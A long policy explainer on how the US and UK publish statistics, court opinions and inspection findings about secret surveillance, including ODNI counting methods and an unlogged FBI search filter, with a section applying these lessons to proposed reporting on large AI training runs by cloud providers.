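# Public reporting on secret monitoring: surveillance statistics, declassified court opinions and their use for oversight of AI computing

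## Secret monitoring and what the public can be told about it

In secret monitoring, a government collects or inspects records without telling the people concerned. Familiar examples are a wiretap on a suspected spy and a demand that a phone company or bank hand over a customer's records and keep quiet about it. Some governments publish information about their secret monitoring. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, issues a yearly statistical report, and the law requires the government to review important surveillance court rulings for release. In the United Kingdom, an independent commissioner inspects the agencies and reports every year.

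The same problem has begun to arise with artificial intelligence, because governments have considered making data-centre operators report who trains large models on their chips. This kind of monitoring has little public record yet, so most of the evidence on how public reporting on secret monitoring works comes from surveillance law.

### The American and British systems

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs national-security surveillance. It covers wiretaps, physical searches, devices that log the numbers a phone has called, and demands for certain business records. The Act also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, made up of eleven federal judges designated by the Chief Justice. In its original role, the court rules on one application at a time. The government names a target, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause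 to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or account in question.

Section 702 of the Act, by contrast, lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise the collection of communications of foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. Once a year, the judges approve the categories of intelligence that the agencies may seek and the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what they collect. The judges do not approve individual targets, so a handful of court orders could cover the roughly 350,000 targets that ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives for 2025. The agencies cannot target Americans under Section 702, but they do collect messages that Americans send to targets.

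A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI for phone subscriber details, call records, credit reports or financial records. The FBI can issue one without first going to a judge, and the information need only be relevant to a national-security investigation. The FBI can also forbid the company that receives the letter from telling its customer.

Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant for the most intrusive powers, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the measure is necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases, the warrant can take effect first, with approval following within three working days. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose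 inspectors later visit the agencies and police forces to see how they used their powers. In the United States, Justice Department and ODNI staff do much of the routine checking, and the government reports the violations they identify to the FISA Court and to Congress.

### Why the people monitored cannot object

Unlike someone whose house the police have searched, a person under secret monitoring usually doesn't know about it and can't challenge it in court, because the proceedings that authorised it took place without him. The privacy scholar Peter Swire, in testimony published as Alston & Bird's *The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, explains that Congress wanted to avoid tipping off targets, who could respond by changing phones, and to prevent diplomatic incidents. Both reasons still hold.

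American law does require notice when prosecutors intend to use FISA surveillance against someone in court, and the defendant may then ask the judge to exclude the material. By ODNI's count, the government gave such notice in four criminal proceedings in 2023, two in 2024 and six in 2025. None of these notices concerned Section 702, so no new defendant gained the chance to challenge Section 702 surveillance in criminal court during those three years. The twelve proceedings are not directly comparable with the number of targets, because foreigners abroad seldom stand trial in the United States and most intelligence never becomes evidence.

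Civil suits face a different obstacle, since only the government can see the records that would show whether the plaintiffs were monitored. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702, arguing that their foreign contacts were likely targets. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would.

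Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who cannot prove that anyone monitored them. A US executive order of October 2022 set up a comparable procedure for residents of qualifying countries, but complainants never learn whether the agencies collected anything about them. Phone and internet providers are better placed to challenge monitoring because they know about the orders they receive and can contest them. But a provider has its own interests, and it is usually not allowed to tell the customer.

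If telling each person would defeat the monitoring, the government can still tell the public something about the monitoring as a whole. Readers of such a publication can learn whether the agencies have hundreds of targets or hundreds of thousands, and judge whether they want a law that permits this, though they can't learn whether an agency has read their own email. Legislators can make the same judgment, and in the United States they have to, because Congress wrote an expiry date into Section 702 and in April 2024 renewed the law for only two years. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported in November that the law had expired in June, that existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, and that members of Congress were divided over whether to demand warrants as a condition of renewal. Much of the evidence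 that outsiders can bring to that debate comes from what the government chose or was required to publish.

### Counts, legal interpretations and inspectors' findings

A government can keep individual cases of monitoring secret and still publish three kinds of information about them. Counts, such as the number of orders, targets or record demands in a year, show how much monitoring takes place. Legal interpretations, mainly court opinions, show what reading of the law the monitoring relies on. Inspectors' findings show how well officials followed the rules.

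A programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran until 2015 shows why statistics are a poor substitute for court opinions. It relied on the part of FISA that covers business records. The Next Web's *US government publishes its first ever NSA transparency report via Tumblr* (2014) records that the government reported 178 applications under that provision for 2013. Some of the resulting orders required phone companies to hand over, every day, the numbers, times and durations of practically all their customers' calls, though not the conversations. The statute allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the FISA Court had accepted that all the call records were relevant because terrorists' records would be somewhere among them. The public could learn this only from the court's reasoning or a leak, since someone who saw just the figure 178 could have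 assumed the provision was used modestly, in perhaps a few hundred investigations.

A reader who had both the count and the legal theory would still not have known that NSA was breaking the conditions the FISA Court had set for searching these records. The court found the violations in 2009, and its sanctions, according to Alston & Bird, included a temporary ban on the agency's access to one of its own databases. The public got this information about compliance from opinions that the government declassified years later. The categories overlap, since a court opinion can contain an inspector's finding and an inspector's report can contain counts, but a government can still disclose a lot about one category and nothing about the others.

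When ODNI published its first surveillance figures, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, objected in *ODNI Declassifies Data on Frequency of Surveillance* that they gave a rough sense of scale but no basis for judging whether the surveillance was useful or legitimate. A count of orders doesn't show how many operations rested on wrong information or how many produced valuable intelligence. Inspectors might find some of the errors, but agencies mostly assert the value of the intelligence in general terms.

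### How the reporting duties began

Before 2013 the American public had little information about secret surveillance. The Justice Department sent Congress an annual report with a few totals, and officials who practised before the FISA Court were almost the only people who knew its procedures. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency, including a court order for telephone records. That month President Obama directed the intelligence agencies to declassify as much as they could about these programmes, and in August the Director of National Intelligence ordered that surveillance statistics be published every year.

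The result was ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* (2014), published on Tumblr on 26 June 2014. Scans of the original show that it was marked Top Secret, with a declassification date at the end of 2039, and that the Director had released it three days before publication. The report gave totals for 2013, including 1,767 FISA orders and 19,212 national security letters. It also separated business-records collection about a specific subject from bulk collection, an admission that a single total would have been misleading. According to FAS, civil liberties groups still thought the estimates of people affected were bound to be too low.

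All this rested on a presidential instruction that a later president could have withdrawn. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 made the practice law. It required annual counts and the release of significant FISA Court opinions as far as the government could make them public, and it gave companies the right to publish, within set ranges, how many demands they receive. By then the court had started to release opinions on its own initiative. Congress added further counts in later renewals of FISA, and in 2024 it set a 180-day deadline for the declassification review of significant opinions. The statistical report published in April 2026 was the thirteenth.

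Snowden's documents also described the work of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and the reviews that followed led to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Britain already had commissioners who inspected the agencies and reported each year, but three separate offices covered different powers. The Act merged their work under one Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must report annually to the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister must publish the report but may leave out passages on grounds such as national security.

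### What monitoring of AI computing would involve

Compute means processing capacity, chiefly the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Data centres house these chips by the tens of thousands, and many developers rent them from a cloud provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that this makes the provider a convenient point for monitoring the industry. The provider already holds billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. It could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. It would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer used or what tests it ran on the model.

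Compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a government about large training runs, chip clusters or the customers who rent them. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed such a duty for US cloud providers with foreign customers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* repeats the department's example, in which a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a large AI model on a US provider's machines.

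Suppose the agreement is for 25,000 chips over 120 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40 per cent of that speed. The job would then take about 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 executive order had asked developers themselves to report. The provider can calculate this from the rental contract and its own usage data. If the planned model met the department's technical criteria, the provider would have had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of learning about it, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). According to FedScoop, the report would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address.

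President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still listed as a proposal in a copy that a legislation database collected that March. It is still a useful model of such monitoring. The reporting duty would be public, so a foreign developer could guess that its provider might report it. But the developer would not necessarily know whether the provider had filed a report, who had read it, or whether officials had then demanded more records. If they had, the developer's position would be close to that of a bank customer whose records the FBI has obtained with a national security letter.

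### Two objections to publishing figures

A government could publish how many training runs providers reported under such a scheme, how often officials asked for more records, and how many companies they penalised. One objection is that these figures would help people avoid detection. If they showed that no provider in a certain region had ever filed a report, a developer might take its business there. If they showed that officials only followed up the largest runs, it might split its job into smaller pieces. Heim and colleagues regard evasion as an unsolved problem even without publication, and they warn that developers may move to countries with laxer oversight. Intelligence agencies make a related argument about their own figures. ODNI often declines to explain why a total rose or fell, saying that the explanation would reveal sensitive information. The objection applies much more strongly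 to figures broken down by provider, region or method than to a single national total for the year.

The other objection concerns business secrets, and surveillance statistics are a poor guide to it because they cover so many people. A total of 350,000 targets reveals little about any one person. But very few companies can afford to train the largest models, and competitors could infer a good deal about a company's plans and costs from how much compute it uses and when. A yearly total may therefore reveal nearly as much as a company's own report. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to get the other's.

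## How the US annual report counts surveillance

How much a published total reveals depends on what officials count. In its report on 2025, ODNI counted court orders, targets, unique identifiers, search terms, searches, names, letters and the requests inside them. A reader who picks the wrong figure can misjudge the scale of a surveillance power by a factor of 100,000.

Section 1873 of Title 50 of the US Code, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the figures every April for the previous calendar year. The Director must give exact totals for orders and national security letters, but may give a "good faith estimate" for targets, identifiers and most search figures. Congress added the number of Section 702 targets to the required figures in 2018. Before then, the Director's office had been publishing it voluntarily.

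The section sets no penalty for lateness. ODNI released its figures for 2024 on 5 May, after the deadline (ODNI, 2025), and its figures for 2025 on 1 April (ODNI, 2026). The body that administers the federal courts publishes a separate annual report on the FISA Court's work, with the numbers of applications the judges granted, modified and denied.

These are the main figures that ODNI gives for 2025:

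| Power | Orders or letters | Targets | Identifiers or requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps, searches and other collection that requires probable cause | 278 orders | 606 | not published |
| Section 702 | 3 orders | 349,823 | not published |
| Pen registers, which log the numbers or addresses in contact with a phone or account | 1 order | 1 | 19,484 identifiers |
| Business records | 3 orders | 3 | 268,369 identifiers |
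| National security letters | 8,865 letters | not published | 29,203 requests |

### Orders

In the US annual report, an order is a FISA Court decision that grants or refuses a government application. Each renewal counts as a new order. An order approving surveillance of an American abroad under Section 704 of FISA lasts at most 90 days, so watching one person for 360 days takes at least four orders. A rise in orders can therefore mean that more people were under surveillance or that the same people were watched for longer. Amendments don't count, so surveillance of an existing target can expand without changing the total, as when the court adds a newly discovered second email account to an existing order.

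For the powers that require probable cause, the number of orders fell from 342 in 2024 to 278 in 2025, while targets rose from 602 to 606. Counting only orders would make this surveillance appear to have shrunk by almost a fifth. The two counts can differ because one order can cover several targets, and several orders can cover one target. In 2013, orders outnumbered targets, 1,767 to an estimated 1,144.

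The total also includes refusals. In January 2025 the court denied an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique, and ODNI counted that decision among the 278. ODNI says its counting methods do not change, but its description of this rule has changed. In the previous edition, ODNI wrote that the pen-register total covered only orders granting an application, whereas the current edition includes denials. The difference probably hasn't affected the latest figures, since the single pen-register order in each of the past two years led to data being collected and so must have been an approval.

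Of the three orders in the Section 702 total for 2025, two dealt with the same certification, and one of those was a refusal. A certification describes a category of intelligence the agencies want to collect. On 20 February the court rejected a new certification on the international drug trade because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out a strict enough standard for handling information about Americans. The government amended the rules, and the court approved the certification on 9 April. The other order, issued on 18 March, renewed the existing certifications on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments.

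The courts' own report instead counts each certification as a separate order. If each of the three subjects in the March renewal had its own certification, that one decision appears as three orders. A reader who saw different totals in the two reports could easily suspect concealment, even though the totals differ only because of the counting method.

### Targets

ODNI defines a target as an individual, a group, an organisation or a foreign power. For surveillance that requires probable cause, the office counts one target if the court approves four applications against the same target, and four if the court approves one application against four targets.

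Targets are harder to count under Section 702 because analysts often start with a phone number or email address and don't know who else uses it or what other accounts its user has. Each address counts as a separate target until analysts have evidence that several belong to the same one. If NSA collects messages from three addresses that all belong to one arms dealer, they count as three targets until an analyst connects them and as one afterward, even though NSA is still collecting from all three.

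The office prefers this rule because it reduces the risk of understating how many people the agencies target. But a whole organisation can also count as one target, which can make the figure too low. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the total is too high or too low overall. It is still good evidence of scale, since no plausible error is large enough for the true number to be a few thousand rather than 350,000, but it is weak evidence of the exact number of people.

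The number of targets is also fairly good evidence of a trend. The office gives 268,590 targets for 2023, 291,824 for 2024 and 349,823 for 2025, up 20 per cent on the year before. The figure has risen every year since publication began except 2020, when it fell, probably in part because of the pandemic. The number of orders rose from one in 2023 to two in 2024 and three in 2025, but it is very little guide to how much surveillance grew.

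The FBI never receives most of this material, because it may receive Section 702 data only about targets relevant to one of its open, full national-security investigations. Such targets made up 3.67 per cent of the total in 2024 (about 10,700) and 3.02 per cent in 2025 (about 10,600), so their number hardly changed while the total grew by 58,000. This matters in the debate over warrants because critics object most to the FBI's searches, which cover a small part of what the agencies collect.

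Targets of the older, individual orders can also be Americans. In 2025, an estimated 49 of the 606 targets were U.S. persons, down from 59 of 602 the year before.

### Identifiers

The count of unique identifiers gives some idea of how many people surveillance reaches beyond its targets. It includes the target's phone numbers and email addresses and those in contact with them. ODNI explains the method with a fictional business-records case in which John Doe has an email address with each of three providers. The FISA Court approves one application and directs all three to produce records, and each hands over ten other addresses that were in contact with his.

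The result is one order, one target and 33 identifiers. The identifiers are John Doe's three addresses and thirty others, assuming that no correspondent appears on more than one list. If the same ten people had written to all three of his addresses, there would be 13 identifiers, because each address counts only once.

The real figures are much larger than those in the example. In 2025, three business-records orders against three targets yielded 268,369 identifiers, or about 89,000 per target. The year before, eight orders against five targets had yielded 63,260, less than a quarter as many. The office gives only the general explanation that targets vary in how many identifiers they use, which affects how many others are in contact with them. An organisation would presumably have far more contacts than an individual, but the report doesn't show whether any of the three targets was an organisation.

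The only pen-register target in 2025 accounted for 19,484 identifiers, compared with 30,301 for the only target in 2024. Pen registers are not allowed to record what people say or write, so these figures measure contacts, not messages read.

The number of identifiers can differ from the number of people, because one person may use several phone numbers, and a number may belong to an airline's booking line or a hospital switchboard. The count also leaves out some records. For example, it excludes a customer's phone number if the FBI obtains it on a paper receipt from a shop. The published totals need checking too. The 2023 total for business records is 5,412 in ODNI's previous edition and 5,421 in the current one, probably because someone swapped two digits.

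By law, the office must replace an estimate below 500 identifiers with the phrase "fewer than 500". If John Doe's case were the only business-records order of the year, the public would see that phrase instead of 33. The law requires this for the identifier count, which mixes the target's addresses with everybody else's, but not for the number of orders or targets. The office therefore publishes that there was exactly one pen-register target.

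The broad version of the business-records power, which reaches "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, expired in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun or offences that had begun or occurred by then. Other investigations fall under an older, narrower law that covers only hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities, vehicle rental companies, and carriers such as airlines. All the orders counted for 2023 to 2025 used the broad version. Fewer and fewer cases qualify for it, so the low and declining number of orders is weak evidence that the FBI has become less interested in business records.

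### The call records of 2016 to 2018

The largest gap between the number of targets and the number of records came from a power that no longer exists. Congress created this narrower power in 2015 to replace NSA's bulk collection of call records. With a court order, NSA could get records of a specific target's calls and of calls involving the numbers that the target had been in contact with.

In 2017 there were 40 orders and 40 targets. Just Security's *Intel Community's Annual Transparency Report Raises Questions* reports that there were 40 orders and 42 targets in 2016, and that the number of records more than tripled from that year's 151,230,968. SC Magazine's *NSA collected 530 million calls and texts in 2017* puts the 2017 total at 534.4 million. The magazine's headline shows how easily the records NSA collected about calls and texts can be mistaken for the calls and texts themselves.

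For 2018 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 14 orders, 11 targets and 434,238,543 call records, or about 39 million records per target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reports that these records concerned more than 19 million different phone numbers. The same programme in the same year can therefore be accurately described by any of four counts, which range from 11 targets to 434 million records.

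Much of the multiplication comes from the second step. If a target is in contact with 500 numbers, and each of those with 500 others, the records can cover 250,000 numbers. A call to a large company can bring in many more. The record totals also include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing, so they overstate the number of separate calls.

According to SC Magazine, an ODNI spokesman told The Hill that the counting method had not changed in 2017 and that the probable causes of the increase were the number of court-approved search terms and the amount of data the phone companies kept. This is plausible, but outsiders could not test it. Techdirt's *Latest ODNI Transparency Report Shows Steep Spike In Unmasking Requests* reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said even the 434 million for 2018 was not the complete total. NSA stopped using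 the power in 2019 and deleted the records, and the power expired in March 2020.

Just Security used the published numbers to question whether the 2015 reform had narrowed surveillance as much as Congress intended. It could do so because ODNI published the number of records, which section 1873 does not require, along with the numbers of orders and targets. The number of orders was the same in 2016 and 2017, so on its own it would have shown no change.

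### Searches

Agencies can search messages collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. ODNI counts these U.S. person queries differently depending on the data searched. For the contents of messages, it counts each distinct search term once, so two email addresses belonging to the same person count as two, however many times analysts search with them. For metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, it counts every search, so fifteen searches with one phone number count as fifteen.

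In 2025 NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 7,724 terms to search the contents of communications, slightly fewer than the 7,845 of 2024 but about twice the 3,755 of 2023. NSA also ran an estimated 8,328 metadata searches. The two figures cannot meaningfully be added, because the first is a count of terms, in which a term that analysts use a hundred times counts once, and the second is a count of searches. The CIA and the counterterrorism centre search contents and metadata together, so their searches are reflected only in the first figure.

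For the first figure, NSA counts the terms it has approved, including any that analysts never use. The office thinks this makes the total slightly too high. Neither figure gives the number of Americans involved, because one person could account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses, and a company can count as a U.S. person. When analysts don't know whether a term belongs to an American, they follow their agency's rules for when to presume that it does, and the totals include those presumed cases.

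The FBI counts unique terms too, but with an exception that can inflate its total. Its staff can run many searches at once in a batch job. If only one of 50 search terms in a batch concerns an American, the FBI still counts 50 U.S. person queries. It does this partly to ensure that the stricter rules for searches about Americans apply to the whole batch. The FBI reported 3,486 approved batch queries for its 2025 reporting year but not how many of the terms concerned Americans, so readers cannot subtract the excess.

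The FBI's annual total also covers a different period, December to November, to match the quarterly figures that the FISA Court requires. The FBI would therefore count a search on 15 December 2025 in its 2026 figure, while another agency would count the same search in 2025.

The count of searches made only to find evidence of a crime includes repeated terms, whereas the FBI removes duplicates from its overall total, so dividing one by the other would not give a true percentage. Congress banned most of these searches in 2024 but left exceptions for threats to life and for litigation, where prosecutors may have to find and disclose evidence that helps a defendant. The FBI ran 1,081 of them in its 2025 reporting year, up from 113, and all were for litigation. Staff looked at Section 702 results after 245 of them.

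### Names in intelligence reports

When NSA writes an intelligence report that mentions an American, it usually replaces the name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". Officials who receive the report can ask for the name, and NSA may supply it if they need it to understand the intelligence. Officials call this unmasking.

NSA unmasked 12,873 identities from Section 702 reports in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure in the United States, and gives the same explanation for the high total of 31,330 in 2023. Since companies count as U.S. persons and an email address can count as an identity, many of the unmasked identities may have belonged to the hackers' intended victims, but ODNI gives no breakdown.

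Agencies received 14,174 unmasking requests in 2025, about 12 per cent more than in 2024, and approved 13,380 of them at least in part. One request can cover any number of identities, so a count of requests can differ greatly from a count of identities. These figures cover every intelligence agency except one, whose numbers were missing, and include information collected under powers other than Section 702, so they aren't directly comparable with NSA's 24,487.

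The office also counts the NSA reports that drew on Section 702 and mentioned Americans. NSA issued 4,043 of these in 2025. Of them, 2,423 concealed at least one American's identity and 2,000 openly named at least one, so 380 must have done both. The number of reports openly naming Americans rose from 1,243 in 2023 to 1,531 in 2024 and 2,000 in 2025. But when a report combines several sources, NSA's records don't readily show whether the American's identity came from Section 702 or another source.

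### National security letters

ODNI counts both national security letters and the requests in them. If the FBI sends a provider one letter asking about three email addresses, ODNI counts one letter and three requests. In 2025 the FBI issued 8,865 letters containing 29,203 requests, an average of 3.3 per letter. It issued more than twice as many letters in 2013.

The number of letters and the number of requests can move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2024, letters fell from 11,158 to 10,854 while requests rose from 32,946 to 37,267. Requests are the better measure of how much the FBI asks for, but they greatly exceed the number of people they are about, because the FBI may send letters about one suspect to a bank, a credit agency and several phone and email providers. The Justice Department gives Congress a separate figure for certain requests about different Americans, which is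 closer to a count of people but leaves out foreigners.

### What nobody counts

Some totals are low because their definitions are narrow. The law requires a count of the times the FBI used Section 702 material to open a criminal investigation of an American who was not considered a threat to national security. The count was zero in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It covers only new investigations opened by the FBI's Criminal Investigative Division. It would still be zero if agents had used the material in an investigation already under way or against someone they considered a threat.

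The report leaves out much intelligence collection. Its counts of orders and targets cover FISA, but agencies also collect communications abroad under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs much other intelligence work. That collection appears only in the figures on unmasking requests. The report also does not count the personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups that want limits on both these purchases and searches of Section 702 data for Americans' messages. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that agencies have left Section 702 searches run with filtering tools out of the annual total.

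The most important missing figure is the number of Americans whose calls, texts and emails the agencies collect because they were in contact with a foreign target. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes this collection. Congress did not include an estimate of the number among the items it listed in section 1873. The law requires a count of identifiers for pen registers and business records, but not for Section 702, by far the largest programme in the report.

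The published figures are consistent with a wide range of estimates for how many Americans' messages the agencies have collected. If one in a hundred of the 349,823 targets had exchanged messages with one American, each a different person, the total would be about 3,500 Americans. If every target had exchanged messages with ten Americans, again all different, it would be about 3.5 million. The counts of search terms and unmasked names don't narrow this range, because most of the Americans whose messages the agencies hold may never be searched for or appear in a report.

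Estimating how many Americans the surveillance affects would be difficult. An email address does not reveal its user's nationality, so analysts would have to look into people they would otherwise have left alone. They could limit this intrusion by examining a random sample, and the law already allows estimates for most of the other figures it requires. Without an estimate, members of Congress know roughly how many foreigners are targets but not whether thousands or millions of Americans are affected, yet they have to decide whether searches for Americans' messages should require a warrant.

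## When a published count leaves activity out, and how counts can be checked

The FBI's count of its searches for Americans bears directly on whether Congress should require warrants, and it has fallen a long way. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board's staff wrote and the board itself never voted on, gives these totals for years that run from December to November:

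| Year | U.S. person query terms | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | down 52 per cent |
| 2024 | 5,518 | down 90 per cent |
| 2025 | 7,413 | up 34 per cent |

A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), highlights the 94 per cent drop in these totals since 2022, while Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* leads with the latest increase. According to the FBI letter to Congress that the article draws on, 38 per cent of searches returned Section 702 data in 2024 and 28 per cent did in 2025. About 2,100 searches therefore returned data in each year, even though the FBI ran more searches in 2025.

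A falling total can hide an increase in one category. FBI searches for politicians, journalists, religious leaders and their organisations, which require special approval, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board's staff that it had not formally studied the reasons, but that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules probably explained the rise.

Some accounts give a much higher figure for 2022. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online reference article, puts it at about 204,000 and attributes the number to ODNI. The difference most likely comes from repeated searches, which an older counting method included and the count of unique terms leaves out. If so, about 85,000 of the 204,000 searches were repeats, and removing them lowered the total by about two-fifths even though agents did nothing differently.

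Comparisons with earlier years are even riskier. The board's staff report 3,171,012 searches for the first half of 2021 and 223,041 for the second, and both figures appear to include repeats. Almost all the searches in the first half came from a few large batch jobs by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of Russian attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Until that summer, the FBI's system also searched Section 702 data unless FBI staff opted out, so some searched it by accident. The FBI then began requiring staff to opt in.

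### The filter that ran searches

The FBI's total depends on what its computers record as a search. Since 2014 one of its main systems for storing FISA material has had a "participants filter". An analyst first ran an ordinary search, then used a drop-down menu or search bar to pick a case file or a target's account. The filter listed the people in contact with that target and showed how often each appeared. Choosing one brought up that person's messages.

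Suppose the first search returns 5,000 messages to and from a foreign arms dealer, and twelve of them are to or from a woman in Ohio. The analyst may never have heard of her, but with the filter he can read her twelve messages together. If he had typed her email address into the search box instead, the FBI would have counted a U.S. person query. Since April 2024 he would also have needed a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or FBI lawyer. He needed neither to use the filter, and the system was not set up to record each use.

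The law did not define "query" when the FBI introduced the filter. Congress defined the term in 2018 and required a record of every term used to search for an American. The FBI kept treating the filter as a way to sort results it already had, so it did not add the usual prompts or logging.

Justice Department (DOJ) reviewers found the problem at an FBI field office in August 2024. The FISA Court ordered further reporting the next month. In February 2025 the department concluded that choosing a participant ran a new search of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off that month. Later in 2025 it restored the filter in a version that requires the usual approvals and records each use as a query.

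The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 18 March, set out the department's conclusion and recorded that the department had no access to historical data that would show whether the filter searches had followed the rules. The board's staff later reported that nobody could establish how often analysts had used the filter. The court still approved another year of collection and found that the FBI seemed to be getting better at following the standard for searches. When ODNI (2025) published the opinion that September, thirteen months after the reviewers had spotted the filter, its announcement mentioned the improvement but not the filter.

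The court described a similar difficulty with automatic alerts in an FBI system. The alerts marked stored items for staff, and running them may have involved searches. The FBI could not determine which marks had come from the alerts.

A logged search can still be left out of the total if the analyst labels it wrongly. The government's December 2024 quarterly report listed 56 searches that agencies had wrongly recorded as not involving an American and 261 with the opposite mistake, 113 of which were deliberate entries for system tests. The errors that inflate the total may outnumber those that reduce it partly because DOJ is more likely to find them. It checks every FBI search labelled as a U.S. person query but only a sample of the others.

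### The sealed ruling of March 2026

The FISA Court reportedly found that similar tools were still in use a year later. Its ruling of 17 March 2026 remained sealed in late October, past the legal deadline for its release, so what follows is based on press accounts.

Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed person, that the judge raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, NSA and other agencies. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a similar account from The New York Times. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the Times also reported that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters because narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search for that person. The Justice Department reportedly appealed,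 and no outcome was public by 27 October.

If these accounts are accurate, the problem extends beyond the filter that the FBI repaired in 2025. It would also affect ODNI's 2025 total for NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, though nobody outside the government can say by how much.

### What the missing searches do to the totals

Critics and defenders of Section 702 disagree about what the filter shows. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal policy institute that wants Congress to require warrants, argues that the reported decline for 2024 is based on incomplete data and that the real number is probably unknowable. It makes the same criticism of the FBI, NSA and CIA totals for 2025, relying on press accounts of the sealed ruling. It also says the FBI's conduct evaded the 2024 law.

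According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a legal blog post that supports renewal, officials did not originally see narrowing the results as a separate search, but DOJ decided that it was one, and the FBI now records it. The oversight board's staff add that the risk to privacy was probably minimal, since the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned.

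The dates support the defenders on motive. The FBI introduced the filter four years before the legal definition of a query and ten years before the 2024 law, so it can't have done so to get around either. But the count is still incomplete, even if the omission was an innocent mistake.

The argument about privacy is weaker. Every search of Section 702 data, including one for the Ohio woman's email address, retrieves only messages the government already holds. Congress still requires approval for such a search because it picks out one American from a mass of material the agencies collected for other reasons. The filter also picked out one American, but from a smaller set of messages.

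The effect on the trend depends on how often analysts used the filter to read Americans' messages. If they did so 20,000 times a year, total searches would have fallen from about 77,000 in 2023 to 25,500 in 2024, a drop of 67 per cent instead of 90. If they used the filter more after the 2024 law made ordinary searches slower, the drop would have been smaller still. Only a very large number of missing searches would cancel the decline altogether, but without logs nobody can rule that out. Some of the increase in 2025 may also be filter searches that the FBI counted for the first time.

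### Three compliance rates from the same reviewers

Officials also publish the share of the FBI's searches that followed the rules. One rate comes from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered when it renewed Section 702. The three most prominent rates differ slightly:

| Rate | Source | Period | Searches covered |
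|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | April to November 2024 | The FBI's U.S. person queries |
| 98.6% | DOJ Office of the Inspector General | 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025 | About 9,089 searches that the FBI labelled as U.S. person queries |
| 98.9% | *Section 702 By the Numbers* | Not stated | Searches that the FBI labelled as U.S. person queries and DOJ reviewed |

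These rates are meant to cover every search with the right label, not a sample. At the FBI's 2025 volume, the gap between the lowest and highest rates amounts to about 30 searches a year. The board's staff also give 98.66 per cent for the inspector general's period, but his figures of 127 failures in 9,089 searches give a rate of 98.60 per cent.

Reviews by lawyers in DOJ's National Security Division produced the 98.9 per cent and probably the 98.5. The inspector general's staff relied on those lawyers' judgments and did not assess individual searches. The similar results in the three publications are therefore probably not independent confirmation of one another. If the lawyers were too lenient, all three rates would be too high.

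Of the 127 failures, 68 broke the main legal standard, which requires a specific reason to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence. Most of these involved typing errors or limits that the analyst had promised to apply but forgot. The other 59 met the standard but broke another rule, such as the requirement for prior approval. An official who counts only the more serious failures can therefore cite a compliance rate of 99.3 per cent from the same data.

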